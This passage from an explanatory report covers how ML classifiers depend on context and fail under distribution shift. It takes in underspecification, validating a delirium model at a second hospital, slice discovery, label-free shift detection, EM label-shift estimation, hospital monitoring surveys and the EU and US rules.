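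They illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days people stay infectious. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both versions fit the early case numbers perfectly, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected in the first and less than 5% in the second. More careful fitting can't decide between them, so choosing one requires other information, such as how long patients stay infectious.

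The researchers ran a test on real data with a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies, which differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Then they tested the copies on 3,712 ordinary test images and on 287 images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The copies' AUROCs varied more on the new camera's images, and the smaller number of images doesn't easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). The researchers also compared the calibration of two copies, which was nearly the same on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one. A clinic with that camera could therefore get trustworthy probabilities from one copy and misleading ones from the other, and would have no reason to prefer either based on the ordinary test.

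That test used only one new camera type and fewer than 300 images, but larger tests suggest the same thing. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary pictures, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

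Training several copies of a model can also help developers diagnose a failure. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous. The ink therefore predicts cancer in photographs of these lesions, and any network that does well on them will tend to use it. All the copies should then fail in the same way on unmarked skin, and developers need different training data to fix the problem. If only some copies fail, the training data did not determine whether a model would depend on the context, and developers can choose a copy that passes. They then need to test that copy on new cases, because it may have passed partly by luck. They also need to repeat the tests if they retrain the model.

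### A model that held up at a second hospital

The Mount Sinai delirium model has since passed a test at another site. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a JAMA Network Open study in which staff ran the model live at Mount Sinai Morningside without retraining it. Its AUROC was 0.91 there, compared with 0.94 at the original hospital, and its PPV was 25.9%, compared with 19.4%. The median age of patients at Morningside was about three years higher, and the two groups also differed in ethnicity, dementia rates and the share who had come for surgery.

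This result is much better than the one the German hospitals got by exchanging models. One likely reason is that the two New York hospitals belong to the same health system, so their staff may keep records in similar ways. The German models had also learned from diagnosis codes that each hospital assigned at discharge, while Mount Sinai's learned from a standard bedside assessment by trained staff. Clinicians also chose which words from the notes Mount Sinai's model should use, which may have kept out some local habits. The study can't separate these explanations, and it provides little evidence about hospitals in other systems.

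The AUROCs may be too high. At the original hospital, the model scored 19,615 admissions in 13 months, but staff assessed patients for delirium in only 3,031 and found it in 519. Those 519 are 2.6% of the scored admissions, close to the 3% delirium rate that the published accuracy figures imply. The study therefore seems to have counted unassessed patients as free of delirium. Staff used the scores to decide whom to assess first, so a patient with delirium and a low score could easily go unnoticed and be recorded as a correct prediction. If Morningside worked in the same way, its figure has the same flaw.

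Few other delirium models have been tested even this much. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, a 2026 review of 29 studies, found that most models were developed on past records and only a minority had been tested on new patients as they came in. More complex models did not consistently transfer better than simple ones.

### Contexts that nobody thought to test

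Developers can only swap, remove or hold out a context they have thought of. Zech and colleagues, for instance, came across Mount Sinai's inverted emergency X-rays only when they looked through the images.

*Hidden stratification* occurs when a class contains subgroups that the labels don't distinguish and the model does badly on one of them, such as collapsed lungs without a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) reports relative differences in performance of more than 20% between clinically important subgroups. It describes three ways to find such subgroups. Experts can list and label the likely subgroups beforehand, which is thorough but slow. They can look for a pattern in the model's errors, which depends on their noticing it. Or a program can cluster the cases and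 check whether the error rate differs between clusters.

The third approach is now its own field, often called slice discovery. Domino, a method that Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues published in 2022, uses a network trained on pictures and captions to place similar images close together. It then searches for clusters in which the model being tested makes many mistakes of the same kind, and suggests a description of each in words. The researchers set up 1,235 cases in which they knew which group a model failed on, and Domino found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Image models have improved a great deal since then, so a newer version might do better, but finding no such clusters is weak evidence that the model has no such failures.

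People also have to interpret the clusters. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 users the output of two such methods and asked them to work out where an object detector was failing. The tools helped somewhat more than a simple baseline, but the users still struggled to form the right hypothesis. With enough clusters, some will have a high error rate by chance, so any hypothesis needs checking on new cases.

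A more basic problem is that these methods look for errors, and a contextual prior that holds throughout the test set doesn't cause any. A search through new images from the COVID-19 detectors' original sources would have found almost no mistakes to cluster, but a baseline that used only each image's source would have classified them all correctly. That baseline requires a record of where the images came from. Recording the site, device, date and department for every case takes little effort when the data are collected, and lets developers later test contexts they hadn't thought of at the time.

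## Detecting a broken assumption after deployment

A system that passes every test before release can still fail later because a hospital buys new scanners, a species spreads north or shoppers change their habits. Ordinary software often crashes or displays an error when it has a fault, but a classifier whose contextual prior is out of date usually fails without any such sign, so people rarely find the failure unless they look for it.

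### Why nothing looks wrong

The natural check is to compare the system's answers with the correct ones, but the correct answers often arrive late. As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, a company may learn that a payment was fraudulent only after an investigation, a customer's report or a reversed charge. A lender may learn of a default months after making the loan. Sometimes the correct answer never arrives. For example, someone who misidentifies a beetle with an app's help may never learn of the mistake.

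If a doctor treats a patient because of an alert and the patient stays well, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm, so it can't show whether the alert was right. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation with 130,000 intensive care admissions in which a model's influence on care made its predictions less valid over time.

A system's confidence is a poor guide to whether an assumption has broken, because the system computes it under the old prior. Suppose developers trained a classifier on equal numbers of sick and healthy people. It classifies 90% of each group correctly and gives every answer with 90% confidence. A clinic starts using it during an outbreak, when half the patients are sick, but after the outbreak only 10% are. Of every 1,000 patients, the classifier now flags 90 of the 100 who are sick and 90 of the 900 who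 are healthy, so half of its positive answers are wrong, though it still gives each one with 90% confidence. Tracking overall accuracy alone would not reveal the problem either, because it stays at 90%.

Overall accuracy can also hide a large drop in a small group of cases. If accuracy falls from 90% to 40% on 2% of cases and stays the same on the rest, the overall figure is 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 40% = 89%. To have an 80% chance of noticing that one-point drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, staff would need to check about 5,700 randomly chosen answers. If they knew which 2% of cases to look at, they would need to check only ten answers from that group. An alarm that goes off when six or fewer of the ten are right would sound about 95% of the time if accuracy had fallen to 40%, and about 1% of the time if it were still 90%. This is the best reason to report results separately for each site,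 device and period.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Much monitoring starts with the inputs, because checking them doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of testing whether a batch of new pictures resembles the old ones. Statistical tests work poorly on thousands of raw pixels, so they first reduced each picture to a few numbers. The most useful numbers were the classifier's own scores, one for each class.

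A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the old and new scores for each class by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Ten classes give ten chances of a false alarm, so each test uses a significance threshold of 0.5% to keep the overall risk at 5%.

The researchers artificially altered two image collections with ten classes each, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. The table shows how often the best method detected a change.

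| Change | 100 new pictures | 1,000 new pictures | 10,000 new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large rotations, movements and zooms | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Fewer pictures of one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Slight noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |

The middle row shows pure label shift, the most direct way to break a contextual prior. The researchers removed between 10% and 100% of the pictures of one class, and the best method missed the change in 30% of runs with 10,000 pictures. Bigger changes are much easier to catch. When the outbreak ends at the clinic, the share of positive answers falls from 50% to 18%. Staff who tracked this share could notice the drop within a few dozen patients.

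The test's result also depends on which scores it compares. In the example from the section on wildlife apps, the app mistakes a newly arrived species for a common local one. Its final answers hardly change, because the location prior outweighs the evidence from the photo. But the image model's scores before that weighting would show a surge of photos that look like the new species. A developer can monitor those scores only if the prior is in a separate model, as iNaturalist's is.

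### Alarms about harmless changes

Inputs change all the time, and most changes don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically clear difference between the official training and test pictures of the digit collection, which people generally treat as interchangeable. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, but this made no practical difference to the classifier. In another collection, their test correctly distinguished photographs of objects taken from the front and back halves of a turntable, and again accuracy did not suffer.

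They suggested separating harmful changes from harmless ones by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new. Experts then label the cases it most confidently identifies as new and check the original system on those. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the sample, but it still requires someone who knows the right answers.

Recent methods try to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones without labels. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested 15 existing detectors and a new one on models that make predictions from tables of data. They tested 14 shifts and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy dropped by more than 4.8 points. On one set of census records, the model was 9.4 points more accurate after the shift, yet 12 of the 15 existing detectors raised an alarm almost every time.

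The new detector, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original answers on a new batch while still answering a set of known cases correctly. If the new batch resembles the known cases, these two aims conflict and performance on the known cases suffers. If the batch is very different, the model can do both, and CALD raises an alarm. With the better of the two models tested, CALD detected six of the seven harmful shifts at least 99% of the time. But it avoided false alarms at least 90% of the time on only two of the seven harmless ones.

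Nguyen and colleagues explain why some false alarms are unavoidable. A shift does harm when it brings in more cases that the model gets wrong, but a detector without labels can only measure how far the inputs have moved. The published results are also somewhat favourable to CALD, because the researchers chose one of its settings using data they knew had shifted. CALD does not cover pure label shift, so it would be the wrong tool for the clinic.

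*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar, earlier method from an overlapping group. The method generates many slightly different versions of a model's last layer and records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the original. Unusually high disagreement on new cases triggers an alarm. The paper proves that this avoids false alarms from harmless shifts, but only under assumptions about how the data change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes two more methods. Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to estimate the first one's errors, while Prinster and colleagues use a test that adapts to mild shifts and is meant to react quickly to harmful ones. The 2026 paper criticises such methods for not specifying what the organisation should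 do after an alarm.

Even if nothing changes, a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate will produce two or three false alarms a year, and a hospital that runs it on 20 models will get about one a week. Staff who investigate several of these and find nothing may well stop investigating. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for treating monitoring as formal hypothesis testing, with separate tests for changes in the patients and for losses of performance. The hospital can then at least choose the false-alarm rate.

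### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

A manager would rather have an estimate of current accuracy than an alarm. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) propose a simple way to get one in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Their method uses old cases with known answers to find the confidence threshold at which the share of cases above it equals the system's accuracy. The share of new cases above that threshold is then the estimate of accuracy on the new cases. If a system was right on 90% of the old cases and only 75% of new cases exceed the threshold, its estimated accuracy on the new cases is 75%.

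This method works well for some shifts. On versions of ImageNet with differently collected or drawn pictures, its estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average. Averaging the classifier's confidence gave an error of 6 points, even after calibration. The method's estimates were much worse when familiar broad classes contained kinds of things absent from training, with average errors of 7 to 18 points on four collections.

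A newly arrived species creates a similar difficulty. In the earlier example, the app was 98% confident in its answers for photos of the newcomer, but about 5% of them were correct. Garg's method would probably count nearly all of those answers as correct.

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can avoid such failures without assumptions about the shift. The clinic illustrates why, since it can observe only that positive answers have fallen from 50% to 18%.

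| What really changed | Patients who are sick | Positive answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people became rarer but look the same (label shift) | 10% | 50% |
| Positive-looking patients became rarer, but each result means what it did (covariate shift) | 24% | 10% |

The unlabelled data are identical in both rows. They would also be identical if an equipment fault had made the results meaningless, in which case accuracy could be almost anything. The clinic cannot distinguish these cases by collecting unlabelled data from more patients. It needs other information, such as whether the outbreak has ended.

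Researchers don't always state which assumption they rely on. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) notes that methods that don't use labels can guarantee a false-alarm rate only by assuming something about the model's calibration. A broken contextual prior upsets that calibration.

### Estimating new class frequencies

If the clinic is confident that only the share of sick patients has changed, it can estimate the new share from the classifier's scores and then apply the re-weighting formula. Saerens and colleagues do both with an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between adjusting the scores and updating the estimated share.

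P(class) is the class's frequency in training, P(class | case) is the classifier's original score, and q is the current estimate of the new frequency.

1. Start with q(class) = P(class).
2. For every new case, calculate r(class | case) ∝ P(class | case) × q(class) / P(class), scaled so that the scores for each case add up to one.
3. Set q(class) to the average of r(class | case) over all new cases.
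4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until q stops changing.

At the clinic, 18% of patients have a score of 0.9 for disease and 82% have a score of 0.1. The first round averages these to get 24%. Using 24% as the new disease frequency lowers every patient's score, and the lowered scores average 16%. Further rounds give 13%, 12% and 11%, and the estimate settles at 10%, the true figure. Under covariate shift, the clinic should use the first result, 24%, as its estimate. The algorithm continues past 24% only because it assumes label shift.

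An older method uses the classifier's known error rates. If 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones test positive, and 18% of all patients test positive, then the share *p* who are sick satisfies 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.18, which also gives 10%. With many classes, this calculation can produce negative frequencies, so Daba and colleagues look for the best solution in which every frequency lies between 0 and 1.

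Estimates from real scores are less accurate. When Saerens and colleagues cut one class from half of the cases to 10%, in the experiment described earlier, EM estimated its share at 14.7% and the error-rate method at 18.1%. Re-weighting with the EM estimate still gave an accuracy only 0.4 points below the result with the true frequencies.

They also give a test for whether the frequencies have changed. It divides the likelihood of the new data under the estimated frequencies by their likelihood under the old ones. If nothing has changed, twice the logarithm of this ratio follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are classes. In ten runs at each of nine frequencies, the test detected every real change, the smallest being from 50% to 40%, and raised no false alarms.

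These were good conditions, since the data were artificial and only the class frequencies changed. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* notes that EM is guaranteed to reach the true frequencies only if the classifier is completely calibrated. The classifier must also be reasonably accurate, a requirement that the paper says later work rarely mentions. The usual remedy is to calibrate first and then run EM, as summarised in the title of *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019).

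*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, October 2026) shows how much that first step matters. It examines models that return a probability for each option in a list supplied by the user. These models have not been trained on the user's task, so there is no training frequency to put into the formula. The researchers instead used the model's average prediction on a sample of earlier cases. They then resampled five labelled text collections to imitate changes in class frequencies, and measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

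For Jev, a commercial model, EM without labels reduced the error by 2.7 points on financial news and by 1.8 points on hate speech, where the correction was incomplete. The effect on the other three collections was not statistically significant.

| Method | Jev's average calibration error after the shift |
|---|---|
| No correction | 27.1 points |
| EM without labels | 25.4 points |
| Calibration on labelled examples, then EM | 7.1 points |

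The labelled examples came from before the shift, so the larger improvement did not depend on having correct answers from the new setting. Jev's error on hate speech was already 27.9 points without any shift, so the changed frequencies were not the main problem. Moderate shifts generally did little extra damage. On financial news, the error rate among the answers Jev was confident enough to keep rose only from 20.5% to 20.9%.

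Iqbal and colleagues simulated changes in frequency alone, but real changes in frequency usually come with other changes. Still, an organisation whose model was badly calibrated at the start should not expect EM to fix it later.

### Checking a small random sample

The most dependable and least sophisticated method is to regularly draw a random sample of recent cases, find the correct answers and compare them with the system's. This requires no assumption about what kind of shift has occurred, provided the sample is random and the answers are right.

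Both conditions are easy to break. If staff check only the cases the system flagged, they will never find the ones it missed. The delirium study in the previous section had a related problem because staff used the model's scores to decide whom to assess first. The person supplying the correct answer should also not see the system's answer beforehand, or the two answers will tend to agree.

With 300 random cases and an accuracy near 90%, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. A sample of this size would reveal a large drop in accuracy across all cases, but not a problem affecting only 2% of them, because it would include only about six of those cases. If the organisation has ten sites, checking 30 cases at each takes the same amount of work and would reveal a fall in accuracy to 40% at any one of them.

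A model's predictions can make an estimate from a small sample more precise. The procedure in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses predicted answers for all the recent cases, then corrects the estimate with a few true ones. Suppose a second model, such as a language model acting as a judge, estimates that 8% of 100,000 recent answers are wrong. Experts check 300 of those answers at random and find 14% wrong, while the judge had estimated 9% for the same 300. The judge was 5 points too low on the checked answers, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 is 13%. The better the judge's predictions match the experts' findings, the smaller the uncertainty. Even if the judge is useless, the experts' random sample keeps the estimate unbiased.

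Some outcomes, such as loan defaults, take time to occur, so even a random sample of cases can't be checked immediately. In the meantime, an organisation can monitor the system's inputs and ask staff what has changed. Radiology staff, for example, will know about a new scanner at least as soon as a statistical test could detect the change.

### How many hospitals check

Neither the developer nor the hospital is clearly responsible for these checks. The developer knows which hospitals supplied the training data, but not when a customer changes its laboratory or admission policy. The hospital knows about such changes but often can't tell which ones affect the model's accuracy.

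Bielick and colleagues cite a study of 2,425 US hospitals in which 61% of those using predictive models tested the models' accuracy locally and 44% tested them for bias. The newer figures in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) are higher, and come from a national hospital survey weighted for nonresponse.

| Hospitals that use machine learning and... | 2023 | 2024 |
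|---|---|---|
| tested accuracy for all or most models | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| tested for bias | 45.0% | 56.9% |
| evaluated or monitored models after introducing them | not given | 58.1% |

About four in ten hospitals with such models did not report checking them after deployment. The true number may be higher, because hospitals reported on their own practice, usually through their chief information officer. "Tested accuracy" could also mean anything from a full local validation to a glance at a vendor's report, and the percentages don't distinguish between them.

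In the same survey, 70 to 80% of hospitals said their record software supplier had developed their models. The share that did not know who had developed them rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Those hospitals would have trouble finding out what setting a model was built for.

According to Bielick and colleagues, well-resourced hospitals test AI models more often than rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas. Local validation takes money, statistical skill and enough patients, and a small hospital may see too few cases of a rare disease to test a model. Bielick and colleagues suggest that similar hospitals pool their data and that vendors supply ready-made validation tools. If neither is possible, hospitals could limit a model to common conditions for which it has good evidence. They also question whether a hospital that can't afford to evaluate a system should use it. That is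 a fair point, though some of those hospitals may have no specialist to rely on instead.

A single test at installation is not enough. Bielick and colleagues cite a study that followed four models over 2.5 years and 1.83 million records. The models' performance declined gradually, and the decline was most noticeable at one year.

### What reporting standards ask for

Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are short documents that accompany a model. A card lists the model's intended and out-of-scope uses and reports its results separately for relevant groups, instruments and environments. For the pneumonia network described earlier, a good card would have listed the AUROC at each hospital beside the pooled figure of 0.931.

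TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist for research papers on clinical prediction models. Authors who follow it should report where and when they collected their data, the type of care setting and the number of centres. They should also describe how the test data differ from the development data and any relevant treatment the patients received, which matters for sepsis models.

Neither checklist includes a context-only baseline. Researchers could complete every item for a hip fracture detector without discovering that the scanner and the priority of the order predict fractures better than the image does. A checklist for a paper also can't ensure that anyone monitors the model afterwards. Bielick and colleagues argue more broadly that reporting standards and regulatory frameworks largely assume that technical scores reflect benefits to patients, and treat local context as something to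 control for.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these disclosures for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring and many medical devices. Three of its articles deal directly with the setting in which a system is used.

- **Article 10(4)** requires the training, validation and test data to reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people are meant to use the system, as far as its purpose requires.
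- **Article 13** requires instructions that state the system's purpose and its tested accuracy, along with known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy.
- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. For systems that keep learning, developers must also limit the risk that biased outputs return as inputs, as happens when a recommender trains on clicks it helped to produce.

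The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Whether they apply to credit scoring depends on whether the postponement is in force.

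Article 10(4) of the EU AI Act comes closest to addressing contextual priors, but data can match the intended setting perfectly and still contain a shortcut. If a hospital trains a network on its own X-rays and uses it on its own patients, the data reflect the setting, including the habit of using one scanner for the sickest patients. The Act does not require developers to measure how much of a system's accuracy depends on such habits, and it sets no numerical minimum for accuracy. Many of the systems in earlier sections, including species apps and shopping recommenders, fall outside the high-risk category. The Act also expressly exempts fraud detection from its rules on credit scoring.

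In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI that counts as a medical device. Its final guidance from December 2024 lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes, such as retraining, and then make them without a new application. This removes one obstacle to correcting an outdated prior. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance after release, but such guidance is not binding. Much of the software that advises doctors is not legally a device, and the FDA further relaxed its policy on such software in January 2026.

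Federal health IT rules also cover models inside hospital record systems. Since January 2025, developers of certified record software have had to tell users about the predictive models they supply, including their intended use, how they were tested on outside data and how they are maintained. In December 2025, the office responsible proposed to remove this requirement. Even if the requirement stays, it does not oblige hospitals to test anything. A hospital that wants the context-only score, or notice of changes that could invalidate a model, has to ask for it in the contract.
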